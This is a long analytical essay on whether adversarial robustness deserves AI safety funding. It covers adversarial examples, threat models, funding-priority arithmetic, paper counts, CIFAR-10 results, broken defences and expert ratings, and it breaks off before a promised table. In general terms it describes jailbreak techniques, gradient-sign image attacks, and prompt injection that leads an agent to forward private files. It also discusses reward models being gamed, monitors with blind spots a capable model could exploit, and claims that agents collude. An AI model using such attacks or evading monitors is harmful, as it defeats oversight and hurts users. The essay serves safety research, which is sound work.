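# Adversarial robustness as a priority for AI safety funding and talent

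## What adversarial robustness is and how funders judge a field

Adversarial robustness, also called worst-case robustness, is how well an AI system performs on inputs that an opponent has chosen to make it fail. Average-case performance is how well the system does on ordinary inputs. Computer scientists have written thousands of papers on adversarial robustness but have made slow progress, and people who fund AI safety research, or who are choosing where to work in it, disagree about whether to put more money and effort into adversarial robustness.

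### Worst case and average case

The standard example comes from image recognition. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy started with a photograph of a panda that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled correctly, and shifted its pixel values by roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. A person can't see the difference, but GoogLeNet's label changed from "panda" to "gibbon" (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

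The shift follows a rule:

change to the image = ε × sign(gradient of the classifier's error with respect to the image)

Here ε is the size of the permitted shift. The gradient shows which direction to move each pixel value to increase the classifier's error, and the attacker moves each value by ε in that direction. One such move has almost no effect, but in a classifier that adds up weighted inputs, the effects accumulate. With n inputs and an average weight of size m, they change the sum by ε × m × n. An image has many thousands of pixel values, so a tiny ε is enough to cause an error.

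Good average-case performance doesn't show that a network is robust to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues had a network that misread about 1% of ordinary handwritten digits. After they altered the digits using the same rule with a larger ε, it misread 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%, though people could still read the digits easily. Random noise is also a poor substitute for an attacker. Networks they trained on digits with random noise of the same size still misread between 86% and 90% of the attacked digits.

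Opponents attack language models with text. A chatbot trained to refuse plain requests for instructions to make a nerve agent may comply when the user puts the request into a piece of fiction or adds a string of odd characters found by a search program. Such an input is called a jailbreak. Success is harder to score for jailbreaks than for images of pandas. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten et al., 2025) points out that human raters disagree about what counts as harmful, and that the language models researchers use as judges are often only slightly better than guessing.

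### Threat models, adaptive attacks and adversarial training

Whether a system counts as robust depends on the threat model, which specifies who the attacker is, what they can see and change, and what they want. Most image research assumed an attacker who has full access to the classifier ("white-box" access) but can make only small changes to the picture. Someone attacking a commercial chatbot usually sees only its replies ("black-box" access) but can type anything. Keeping a model secret is weak protection, because attacks built against one model can work on another. Goodfellow and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks differently and tested attacks built against each one on the other. The attacks worked 19.6% of the time in one direction and 40.9% in the other.

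Schwinn and colleagues give the worst case a formal definition:

δ*(x) = the maximum, over all x′ in C(x), of d(f(x), f(x′))

In this expression, f is the model, x is the original input, C(x) is the set of altered inputs that the threat model allows, and d measures how far apart two outputs are. Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for most practical systems. An attack gives a lower bound on it, because it shows that a change of at least that size is possible. A mathematical proof, or certificate, gives an upper bound, but most certification methods either failed to scale to large datasets or needed a great deal of computing. So researchers mostly test defences by attacking them, and a failed attack may only mean that the attack was weak.

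That is why it is important to test defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. For example, if a defence adds randomness to the model to make the gradient useless, an adaptive attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. A few such techniques broke most of the early image defences. According to Schwinn and colleagues, later evaluations found that most of the proposed heuristic defences were flawed, often by using attacks that already existed when the defence came out. They think language models are harder to test, because adaptive testing takes a lot of human effort and, when they wrote, human jailbreakers still outperformed automated attacks.

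Adversarial training means finding inputs on which a model fails and training it on them, usually in repeated rounds. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to ordinary and attacked digits in training, and kept generating new attacks against the current version of the network. Its error rate fell from 89.4% to 17.9% on attacked digits and fell slightly on ordinary ones. The 17.9% was measured against the same one-step attack used in training, so it is a lower bound on the error a stronger attacker could cause. When the trained network misclassified an attacked digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

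### Three jobs for robustness in AI safety

People who call robustness important for safety can mean quite different things. One is preventing misuse, where someone deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. The attacker is the user, who wants something the developer has tried to withhold, such as help with a weapon. The model has to keep refusing however the user phrases the request.

Another job is protecting what FAR.AI, a non-profit AI safety research group, calls helper models, which developers use to train, judge or watch another model. A reward model, for example, scores the outputs of a second model during training. Training pushes the second model towards whatever scores well, including bad outputs that the reward model scores highly by mistake. This can happen without a human attacker, because the training process is itself a search for inputs on which the reward model fails.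 A monitor has a similar weakness. If developers use one model to look for signs of misalignment in another (pursuing aims they did not intend), the monitor has to work on outputs from a system that may be capable enough to find its blind spots.

The remaining job is to keep AI agents from obeying instructions that a third party has planted. This attack is called prompt injection, and its victim is the user. For example, an agent that reads email or web pages for its user may come across an instruction to forward private files to a stranger.

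How much priority someone gives to robustness often depends on which of these they have in mind, so two people who agree on every technical fact can still rank it very differently. A person thinking about misuse may accept a model that sometimes fails, because the company can also watch its traffic and close accounts. Closing accounts doesn't protect a reward model used in a training run, which may have to score a huge number of trial outputs with no customer involved. Prompt injection hurts paying customers, so AI companies have a commercial reason to work on it whether or not philanthropists do.

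### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Funders in and around AI safety commonly compare fields on three factors. Importance is how much solving the problem would matter, neglectedness is how few resources it already gets, and tractability is how much progress additional resources would bring. A crowded field, the opposite of a neglected one, has so many resources that one more researcher or dollar adds little.

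Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, developed this framework in a series of blog posts for GiveWell Labs, a project that became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving. An early version, Open Philanthropy's *Strategic Cause Selection* (2012), said that foundations choose their causes almost entirely from the heart, and proposed looking for, among other things, a shortage of other strong funders. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025) makes much the same criticism. In *Refining the goals of GiveWell Labs*, GiveWell (2013) said it was looking for causes where philanthropic money was unusually low relative to their importance, tractability and opportunities. The three factors seem to have first appeared as a named list in Karnofsky's May 2014 post *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas*, as importance, tractability and crowdedness. The Effective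 Altruism Forum's wiki entry on the framework (Pablo, Leo and BrownHairedEevee, 2022) dates it to around 2013 and adds that Karnofsky's thinking evolved gradually.

Karnofsky's factors were headings for a judgement call. The version that people now calculate with splits the value of an extra dollar into three ratios:

value of an extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share solved ÷ proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase ÷ extra dollar)

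In order, these are importance, tractability and neglectedness. When they are multiplied, the units cancel, leaving good done per dollar. Neglectedness is the easiest to calculate. A dollar is a ten-millionth of a field that spends $10 million a year and a billionth of one that spends $1 billion. For tractability, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours asks what fraction of the remaining problem people would solve if they doubled the effort on it (*A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*).

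The case against crowded fields rests on one further assumption, logarithmic returns: every doubling of resources solves about the same share of the problem. Write S for the share solved, R for the resources, and k and c for constants. Then

S = k × ln(R) + c

and the slope of this curve, which is what one more unit of resources buys, is k/R. If B is the good done by solving the whole problem, an extra researcher is worth B × k/R. That falls as one over the size of the field. Going from 100 researchers to 200 achieves as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, but the larger field needs ten times as many new people to do it, so each of them is worth a tenth as much.

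Owen Cotton-Barratt derived the same form differently in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (December 2014). He modelled research problems that might be easy or enormously hard, and found that the benefit of investing now was kB/z, where z is all the resources invested so far. Strictly, then, past work counts as well as present headcount. But if funding grows at a steady rate f, z is roughly annual spending divided by f, so for fields growing equally fast, it makes no difference whether one compares total past investment or annual spending.

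His example was nuclear fusion. He assumed annual spending of $5 billion, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time the world has spent 100 times as much as it has today. The estimate is (1,000 × 0.5) ÷ (5 × ln 100), or about $22 of benefit per dollar. If annual spending were ten times higher, the estimate would drop to about $2. If success needed 10,000 times today's total spending instead of 100 times, the estimate would only halve, because the formula uses the logarithm of that number. The probability of ever succeeding multiplies the whole result. This matters for a field with a slow record like adversarial robustness. Slow progress may mean that a solution is far off, which lowers the estimate relatively little, or that no solution exists, which would reduce it to zero.

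Logarithmic returns are a rule of thumb with some supporting evidence. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) cites drug development, where American approvals have risen roughly linearly while spending has grown exponentially, consistent with the rule. He expects the rule to break down at the very start and the very end of a field.

### Two ways the rule can fail

The researchers in a large field may be working on the wrong sub-problem. Karnofsky made a similar point in 2014, when he noted that a policy area can have plenty of academic research and hardly any think-tank work. The forum writer Lizka, in *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (a BOTEC is a back-of-the-envelope calculation), recommends treating a neglected part of a popular area as its own problem, provided the boundaries are the same for every factor. It would be equally wrong to count every paper on image classifiers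 as work on reward models and to count only the handful of people working on reward models while crediting them with the value of solving all of AI safety. The older work should still count for something, since some of its lessons carry over, such as the rule against relying on a secret defence. How far to discount the claim that the field is crowded depends on how much else carries over, which is a technical question.

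Diminishing returns may also fail to hold when a field needs a critical mass. If a result takes a team of ten and the field has three people, the fourth adds very little and the tenth adds a great deal. 80,000 Hours accepts that increasing returns might hold at very small scales but doubts that they are common across whole problem areas. Cotton-Barratt mentions a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields and with the square root in new ones. Under a square root, making a field ten times larger cuts the value of an extra person by a factor of about three, compared with ten under a logarithm. Crowding therefore still reduces the value of an extra person in a young field, but by less. A funder may achieve less with a few scattered grants to a very small sub-field than with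 one grant large enough to build a team.

### The scale dispute

All of this assumes that the problem will stay unsolved unless somebody works on it. Some researchers expect larger and more capable models to become robust without research aimed at robustness, in which case extra funding would mostly make that happen sooner. Others expect attackers to keep finding inputs that break even very capable models until someone does that research.

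## The academic literature: how large it is and what it has achieved

### Counting the papers

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, kept a public list of every paper on adversarial examples that he could find on arXiv, the site where most machine learning researchers post their work. The list had a little over 1,000 entries in November 2019 (Carlini 2018, last updated that month) and 13,697 when he stopped adding to it in September 2025. A research group in Tokyo has continued the list since then, adding 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026 (Waseda University, *New pages*), for a total of 16,503.

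The sum is approximate because the two lists select papers differently. Carlini didn't filter his for quality. The Waseda group trained a simple classifier on his entries to estimate, from the words in a new paper, how likely it is to belong with them, and the group lists every paper that scores 40% or more. In a test on papers held back from training, the classifier ranked a randomly chosen paper from Carlini's list above a randomly chosen other paper 99.8% of the time. But 40% is a low cut-off, and the entries for August 2026 include a paper on detecting database attacks in web traffic (73%) and one on spotting machine-written text in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil (71%). If the scores are accurate probabilities, two in five papers that score 60% don't belong. Some papers that do belong will have scored below 40% and been left out.

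The field has well over ten thousand papers and is adding about 2,900 a year. A funder mainly needs to know this order of magnitude, not the exact count.

The three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and the summer of 2026. In a 2026 count, a language model sorted all of them by title and abstract and classed 2,328 (4.2%) as AI safety papers, meaning papers about misalignment or the safety of the most capable models. Papers on truthfulness, reliability and explaining a model's decisions went into a second class, papers on ethics and fairness into a third, and everything else into general capabilities.

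Of the 2,328 papers, 657 are on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and 457 are on alignment training. Adversarial robustness is third with 298 (13%), just ahead of red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures) with 286. Another 199 are on safeguards. Robustness was the largest area from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023.

The 298 can't be all the robustness papers at these conferences. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, wrote that each recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had received between 50 and 100 submissions proposing a defence. The conferences accept 20% to 30% of submissions, so they would have accepted between 30 and 90 defence papers a year across the three. The safety count has 9 papers of any kind for 2019 and 26 for 2020. Most work on image classifiers evidently went into other classes. That is reasonable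 for estimating how many people work on the safety of advanced AI, but it makes the academic field look tiny.

A looser definition raises the count. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research-tracking project at Georgetown University, counts 11,829 English-language AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one American author, which it says is 21% of the world total. That puts the world total at about 56,000, or 24 times the conference figure. Some of the gap is due to the conference count leaving out journals, preprints and smaller venues, but much of it must come from different definitions of safety.

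### Counting the people

In 2025, about 600 people at 68 organisations worked full-time on technical AI safety research, and about 500 more did policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The number of technical researchers had been growing by about 21% a year, which would put it near 750 in 2026.

About 120 of these people worked at organisations that mainly do interpretability, and about 100 at organisations that mainly test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Robustness has no category of its own, and much of the work on it falls into a miscellaneous group with other empirical research. Five small AI security organisations had 21 staff in total. If people divide among areas as conference papers do, about 13% of the 600, or roughly 80 people, work on robustness.

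These figures are rough and probably too low. They leave out academics who work on safety but don't belong to an organisation with that label. They include 15 people at OpenAI and 40 at Anthropic, all 40 under interpretability, although both companies also employ people to defend their models against misuse.

### Two denominators, two verdicts

If returns to research are logarithmic, the value of one more paper is inversely proportional to the size of the field, so the case that robustness is crowded depends heavily on which papers count as robustness research. The table compares robustness under different counts with interpretability, which has 657 conference papers. One more paper enlarges interpretability by 0.15%.

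| What counts as the field | Papers | Growth from one more paper | Compared with interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adversarial-example papers on arXiv | 16,503 | 0.006% | 25 times more crowded |
| Robustness papers in the conference safety count | 298 | 0.34% | 2.2 times less crowded |
| The same, plus red-teaming and safeguards | 783 | 0.13% | 1.2 times more crowded |

A funder who otherwise valued interpretability and robustness equally would put the next grant into interpretability if they used the first denominator, and into robustness if they used the second.

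Headcounts show the same reversal. If an average paper takes one person a year, the literature on adversarial examples represents the work of 2,900 full-time researchers, nearly five times as many as in all of technical AI safety, and one more person enlarges the field by 0.03%. If we count only the 80 or so people in safety organisations, one more person enlarges it by more than 1%.

The figure of 25 is too high because it compares all arXiv papers on robustness with only the conference papers on interpretability, which also has a larger literature outside those conferences. The figure of 298 is too low because it counts none of the older work. A fairer method is to count each older paper as a fraction of a safety paper, depending on how much of it carries over to AI safety. If the fraction is 10%, the effective size of the field is about 1,900 papers, three times as many as interpretability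 has. Robustness is the more crowded field if the fraction is above about 2%, or one in 45.

That is a low bar, though crediting interpretability with its own wider literature would raise it. Whether the old papers clear it depends on what they achieved and how closely the problems of language models resemble those of image classifiers.

### The record on CIFAR-10

Researchers have measured progress most carefully on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as cats, ships and lorries. In the usual test, the attacker may change every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. This limit is the ε of the panda example, set here at 8/255, or about 3% of the range. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a classifier still labels correctly after the attack. An ordinary network that labels 94.78% of unaltered pictures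 correctly has a robust accuracy of 0.0%, whereas random guessing would score 10%.

Until 2020 every team chose its own attacks, so nobody could compare the results. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues described the evaluation of defences as error-prone and likely to overestimate robustness. They set up a public leaderboard that runs the same four attacks, together called AutoAttack, on every entry. By then, according to the RobustBench site, the field had produced more than 2,000 papers, but it was still unclear which approaches really worked. The table gives the best entry from each year, using the lowest score any attack has produced against it.

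| Year | Best robust accuracy | Main ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | adversarial training against a multi-step attack |
| 2019 | 59.53% | extra unlabelled photographs |
| 2020 | 65.87% | larger networks and extra photographs |
| 2021 | 66.56% | better use of altered copies of the training pictures |
| 2022 | 65.79% | no new record |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 50 million computer-generated pictures |

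A technique that adjusts a network after training later raised the 71.07% to 72.08%. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, AAAI 2025) reported 74.97%, which the team measured itself using AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a network by Bartoldson and colleagues first on the leaderboard, so the leaderboard apparently either omits Wu's result or ranks it lower.

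Small differences between leaderboard entries mean little. To save computing time, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* tested networks on a quarter of the pictures and dropped one of the four attacks, and its scores were about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. That difference is larger than the 0.38 points by which the network that set the 2023 record beat the next best.

The best networks have still improved overall, from getting 56 of every 100 attacked pictures wrong in 2018 to about 25 now. Most of the improvement came early, with a drop of 22 percentage points between 2018 and 2020 and 9 more in the four or five years after that.

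Much of the later improvement came from additional training data. The 50 million generated pictures are a thousand times as many as CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures. Wu and colleagues trained the same network on different mixtures of real and generated pictures and tested it with an attack less demanding than AutoAttack. It scored 56.85% when trained on the real pictures alone and 73.77% when nine in ten were generated. They also got gains from a larger network and much longer training. Their smaller network scored 71.31% after 2,000 passes through the data and 72.52% after 6,000, and the 74.97% came from the larger one after 10,000. They put the gain from an earlier team's substantial redesign of the standard network at only 0.4 points.

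This makes it harder to judge what the thousands of papers achieved, because the generated pictures came from diffusion models, which other researchers had developed to make images, not to defend classifiers. Robustness researchers worked out how to use them, but some of the improvement would probably have been impossible in 2018, however much robustness research was done.

The record also allows a crude check on whether returns are logarithmic. Carlini's list and its continuation have doubled about four times since November 2019, while the best score has risen by about 15 points, or roughly 4 points per doubling. At the current pace, the next doubling will take more than five years. At 4 points per doubling, going from 75% to 95% would take five more doublings, or about half a million papers. That figure isn't a literal forecast, since most of the papers on the list had nothing to do with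 CIFAR-10. Still, the trend suggests that funders shouldn't expect much from paying for more of the same research.

Robust networks are also less accurate on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared them with ordinary networks of the same design and found a gap of 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The network that Wu and colleagues trained mislabels 4.2% of unaltered pictures, while the best ordinary classifier in *VanillaBench* mislabels about 0.6%. A company whose customers rarely face attackers would be reluctant to accept seven times as many everyday mistakes.

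ImageNet is a harder collection of larger photographs. The usual test on it allows changes only half as big, yet the robust networks in the same comparison still label no more than 64% of attacked pictures correctly. So even the standard academic version of the problem is some way from being solved.

### Defences that failed

The leaderboard mostly shows defences that held up. Many more looked good in their original papers and collapsed when somebody else tested them.

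In 2017, Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten published methods for detecting attacked images. A year later, they and Anish Athalye examined the defences accepted at ICLR 2018. Carlini later wrote that the vast majority had not improved robustness. They had only made the network harder for standard attacks to search, and slightly modified attacks worked. In 2019, he and many collaborators published detailed guidance on how to test a defence properly.

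Carlini expected the guidance to help. In 2020, he, Florian Tramèr, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Madry picked thirteen newer defences that looked interesting and broke all of them. Ten of the thirteen papers had included an adaptive attack, a clear improvement on earlier years, but the attacks were too weak. The defences failed in the same way as those from 2018, which worried Carlini most. Some papers had argued at length that their results did not come from this known mistake, but in every case they did.

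RobustBench's leaderboard has similar cases. Five defences from 2019 and 2020 score below 8% on it, and three of them had appeared at leading conferences. Even AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. A defence published at NeurIPS 2021 scored 71.28% against it, which would have been a record by a wide margin. Attacks built against the network underlying the defence later cut its score to 64.20%. The original network scores 66.56%, so the defence seems to have made the network slightly less robust.

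Carlini and his colleagues chose defences that interested them, so this is not a random sample of the field. Adversarially trained networks of the kind in the table above have mostly kept their scores. Still, a funder who backed a new type of defence in those years based on its published results would probably have backed one that didn't work.

Carlini gives three reasons for the pattern. Testing a defence well is hard, especially for people trained in machine learning and not in security. Conferences don't have enough qualified reviewers for the number of defences submitted, so some bad ones get through by luck. And someone who has spent six months building a defence has no incentive to break it, because conferences don't publish negative results. He also complains that reviewers reject papers on defences meant to work only against a limited attacker, and accept papers with grander claims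 that turn out to be wrong.

These are reasons to give less weight to the number of papers. A broken defence can still teach people something, but the thirteenth to fail for the same reason as the first adds very little. None of this means that robustness is impossible, and Carlini wrote in the same post that he believed in the research direction.

### Why language models may be harder

Five years later Carlini and Tramèr were more pessimistic. In the position paper *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025), they and their co-authors warned that another decade of work might produce no meaningful progress. The ICML 2026 version has a blunter title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They argue that researchers couldn't solve the image problem even though it was clearly defined, and that the problem is much less clearly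 defined for language models.

A successful attack is defined more broadly for language models than for image classifiers. For image classifiers, limiting the size of the change was a natural rule, since replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog is not an interesting attack. A jailbreak can use any text, because the developer wants the model never to produce certain content, whatever the user types. Some threat models also let the attacker retrain the model or delete parts of it. This would be pointless for an image classifier, because an attacker who can retrain it can trivially make it useless. For a language model it's a serious threat, because the attacker wants the dangerous information and doesn't care what else the model can still do.

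Some inputs that produce harmful text are not attacks in any useful sense. For example, a user who types out something dangerous and asks the model to repeat it learns nothing. Rando and colleagues find no agreed standard for which inputs should count as attacks.

Robustness is also harder to achieve in language models than in image models, mainly because attacks are harder to find. With images, an attacker can follow the gradient, and automated attacks became better than people at finding the worst case. Text is made of separate words and fragments, so an attacker can't take small steps along the gradient. Automated searches on text do little better than random search, and researchers have to give them a proxy goal, such as making the model begin its answer by agreeing to the request.

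If the strongest attacks come from inventive people, adversarial training is also less effective, because a developer can train only against attacks that somebody has already thought of. The mathematical guarantees available for small changes to images have no equivalent for such attacks, because they depend on a limit to what the attacker may do.

Evaluation is also difficult. Using language models as judges can produce errors that don't cancel out, because they make systems look safer than they are. An attack may fool the judge as well as the model, and researchers then record a successful attack as a failure. A defence may contain a filter similar to the judge, or even the same model. It would then block the answers that the judge would have marked as harmful, and get a perfect score even if it stopped nothing else. A defence can also look safe by refusing everything, so testers have to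 measure usefulness too, and a general-purpose model has no single task on which to measure it.

Commercial models add a further difficulty, because companies change them without notice and often patch specific attacks soon after publication. Patching is good for users, but a researcher who repeats last year's test may be testing a different system, and can't tell whether the model has become more robust or only refuses last year's attacks.

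The difficulties vary across the six areas that Rando and colleagues discuss. Prompt injection is easier to evaluate than jailbreaks in one respect, because an experimenter can check whether the agent sent an email it wasn't supposed to send, without a judge having to decide what is harmful. But the attacker can still write anything, realistic test environments are expensive to build, and when Rando and colleagues wrote, few open models were good enough at using tools to serve as a common test subject.

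### Bad evaluation or a hard problem

One reply is that progress has been slow more because of how researchers worked than because of the problem itself. Schwinn and colleagues blame a decade of misaligned research objectives, arguing that researchers chased target scores and neglected rigorous testing. They see language models as a chance to start again by splitting the problem into parts that researchers can measure and reproduce. A related complaint is that the image threat model was artificial. Few real attackers limit themselves to changing each pixel by 3%, so a poor score on that test may be weak evidence about AI safety.

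CIFAR-10 is a reasonable place to check whether bad testing was the main obstacle to progress, because testing there has largely been fixed. Since 2020, researchers have had a fixed threat model, a common set of attacks, public networks and a leaderboard. Scores have climbed more slowly since then, when they should have climbed faster if bad testing had been the main obstacle, and many of the gains came from data and computing power. Better testing was valuable because it stopped people from wasting effort on defences that didn't work, but about a quarter of attacked pictures still fool the best networks.

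But the scores kept rising, from 44% to about 75% in seven years. That looks more like Cotton-Barratt's case of a distant solution than his case of no solution, at least for this version of the problem.

The objection about artificial threat models is harder to settle. Rando and colleagues accept that small changes to pixels were a simplification, but argue that resisting them is necessary because a system that fails against a weak attacker will also fail against a stronger one. They add that researchers could invent similar simplified problems for language models, such as limiting the attacker to an opening of fixed length or a small edit to a sentence. The field has largely studied realistic attackers instead. They also discuss the alternative view that this is a healthy sign, because researchers have finally taken on the real problem, which was always going to look harder than the simplified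 one.

Jailbreaks are hard to prevent because forbidden content can take many forms, and a user can split a dangerous request into harmless-looking questions. Another view is that they should still be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a chatbot only has to avoid certain content, while a classifier has to label pictures of guacamole "guacamole" and never give that label to pictures of cats. Some researchers have tried to find the internal signals that precede a harmful answer and block them. Rando and colleagues point out that similar methods once seemed to detect attacked images, until better attacks got past them, and that the language-model versions have already shown the same weakness.

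They also consider the claim that newer models are plainly harder to jailbreak. They think this may well be true of typical attacks, and of the layered safeguards that companies now put around their models, but they doubt that it shows much about the worst case, since most models they knew of could still produce harmful text under attack. This is a fair point, but if nobody can reliably measure worst-case robustness in language models, nobody can show that it has failed to improve either, so the paper's ICML title is stronger than its evidence supports.

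So the image record and the language-model record deserve different weight. Researchers tested image defences well for at least five years, and progress was slow and resource-intensive. For language models, they have mostly not run the test that would show whether the problem is hard or just badly studied. In that test, several teams would work for a few years on a simplified problem with clear rules, and independent attackers would check their work. Both Rando and colleagues and Schwinn and colleagues recommend research of roughly this kind, though they expect different things from it. Rando and colleagues warn that if the field can't make progress even on carefully limited problems, it has little hope with the broader ones.

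This also affects how much of the older literature to count. Most of the specific defences don't carry over to language models, because many failed on images and the certified ones relied on limits that text attackers don't have. Lessons about testing do carry over, but they fit into a handful of papers. One in 45 is a low threshold, but the 16,500 papers quite possibly fall below it. If so, robustness research aimed at advanced AI is much less crowded than the size of the literature suggests, but the earlier work produced little for its size, which is also a reason to expect less from each new paper.

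## How researchers have rated the field

A few groups of researchers have compared adversarial robustness with other areas of AI safety to try to judge directly how much good more work on it would do. Paper counts don't measure that, though they show roughly how crowded a field is.

### An agenda and its marks

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) sorts safety research into four groups: robustness, monitoring, alignment, and the use of machine learning against outside threats such as cyberattacks. It treats adversarial robustness mostly as a security problem. Its examples are networks that detect intruders or malware, which are of little use if an opponent can evade them.

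They wanted researchers to spend less time on small changes to images. Malware doesn't need to look almost identical to a harmless program, and someone trying to get a picture past a copyright filter can rotate it. They suggested studying changes that people can see, attacks whose form the defender doesn't know in advance, and attackers who can query a system only a few times. They also proposed defences that compare images from several cameras or keep adapting while in use.

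The 2021 paper, written for academics, contained no ratings. Hendrycks later explained that many academics would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential). *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum by Hendrycks and a co-author, covered much of the same ground with a focus on existential risk. It rated twelve areas, giving each one to three marks for importance, for neglectedness and for tractability. The table compares the ratings for adversarial robustness, honest AI (getting models to assert only what they hold to be true) and transparency (which covers much the same work as interpretability).

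| Area | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Transparency | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Researchers gave adversarial robustness three marks for importance because they thought a superintelligent system could be safe only if it was highly reliable, which required robustness. They gave it one for neglectedness because many people already worked on it, and two for tractability because some problems were ready to work on and the research was progressing, if slowly.

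Nine of the twelve areas got three for importance and none got one, so the importance ratings do little to distinguish them. Honest AI's ratings differ from robustness's only in neglectedness. It was a new area, and the researchers expected it to become crowded soon because it was easy to interest other machine learning researchers in the idea. They considered transparency as crowded as robustness and harder to make progress in. Transparency research had a large community and tens of millions of dollars from DARPA, the American military research agency, but had missed its own goals.

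Robustness ranks tenth of the twelve areas whether one adds or multiplies the scores. The researchers who gave the scores did neither, and they declined to put any one area above the rest because they wanted a diversified portfolio. Safety researchers don't seem to have followed the scores. Transparency tied for the lowest total, yet interpretability overtook robustness at the main conferences a year later.

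### The argument from proxies

Hendrycks and his co-author's main argument for the field's importance is the reward-model problem on a larger scale. They expected that AI systems might pursue goals set by other AI systems, such as a model trained to predict how highly people would rate an outcome. That model is a proxy for human values, and a system searching for the highest score will tend to find the proxy's mistakes. They argued that if the proxy becomes hard enough to game, the system will be pushed into doing what people actually want. They added that systems that monitor for destructive behaviour also need to be robust.

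The argument is strongest for a proxy with almost no errors. The researchers wrote that a fully robust model of human values should be safe to optimise, but the value of a partly robust one is much less clear. The best classifiers on CIFAR-10 still get about a quarter of attacked images wrong. A proxy with a similar weakness might survive a weak search but fail against a strong one, so halving its error rate could bring much less than half the benefit of full robustness. The field's three marks for importance are therefore for solving the problem completely, even though its two marks for tractability are only for making slow progress.

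They defended research on images, even though many of the systems they cared about might work with text, because attacks on images were already much stronger than attacks on text. They expected attacks to get stronger as AI systems became more intelligent, so they wanted defenders to practise against the strongest ones available. Rando and colleagues later concluded, more pessimistically, that automated text attacks are too weak for properly training or testing language models.

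Hendrycks and his co-author also claimed that general progress in AI barely helps robustness. No model had reached human-level robustness even on MNIST, a very simple set of handwritten digits, and they saw no affordable way to get there by scaling up. They pointed out that Tesla had collected petabytes of driving data without making its cars reliable in unusual situations, although this example concerns rare events more than adversaries.

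If the claim is true, AI companies won't make their models robust just by making them more capable. Funders can also pay for robustness research without speeding up AI in general, which was one of the criteria for getting onto the list. This seemed likely to hold for images, since adversarial training made classifiers considerably worse at ordinary pictures. The researchers were less sure about text, where examples that people had written by hand to fool a model seemed to improve its general abilities. Most of their evidence came from image models, so it doesn't settle the dispute about scale for language models.

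### What they thought was missing

The single mark for neglectedness came with exceptions. Academics rarely studied the robustness of large models because they couldn't afford the computing power. Researchers had also done little on attacks whose form isn't known beforehand, or on attackers who can do much more than change a few pixel values by 3%. A proxy for human values would face these conditions, so the fewest people were working on the problems that mattered most to the argument for importance.

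They also claimed, in one line and without evidence, that robustness research helps to build a safety community and improve safety culture. This is plausible, since robustness is a respectable academic subject and a researcher can work on it without holding any view about existential risk. But that respectability also helps to explain why the field is crowded.

They listed criticisms as well, without endorsing all of them:

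- Most researchers study particular small changes to images and ignore unforeseen attacks and large distortions.
- Little knowledge had passed between work on images and work on text, and it was unclear how much images would matter for advanced AI outside perception.
- Robust models were much worse at ordinary tasks, and this might remain a costly safety measure even though researchers were reducing the cost.
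- Any two intelligent agents that can reason about each other will collude, whatever their goals, so there is no point in hardening one against the other.

The criticism about images and text is the most damaging, because it weakens the case for practising on images. If defences don't carry over from images to text, defenders learn only general lessons from practising against a strong opponent on images. The argument that collusion is inevitable is greatly overstated. A reward model that only outputs a number has little scope to collude, though the worry is more reasonable for a capable monitor that watches a copy of itself.

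### A survey of 53 experts

Two people gave the marks. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) surveyed a larger group for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew. Fifty-three did so between December 2024 and March 2025.

Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first, on importance, was that solving the area's main problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The second, on tractability, was that about $10 million in extra funding over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied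 the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25.

The survey had no question about neglectedness, but the question about $10 million should capture some of it, since respondents who consider existing spending will give a crowded field a lower score. If respondents did consider existing spending, and not just how hard the problem is, the promise score is a better guide to the next grant than importance alone.

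After dropping 29 areas that had too few ratings, they ranked the other 76. The table shows the areas closest to adversarial robustness.

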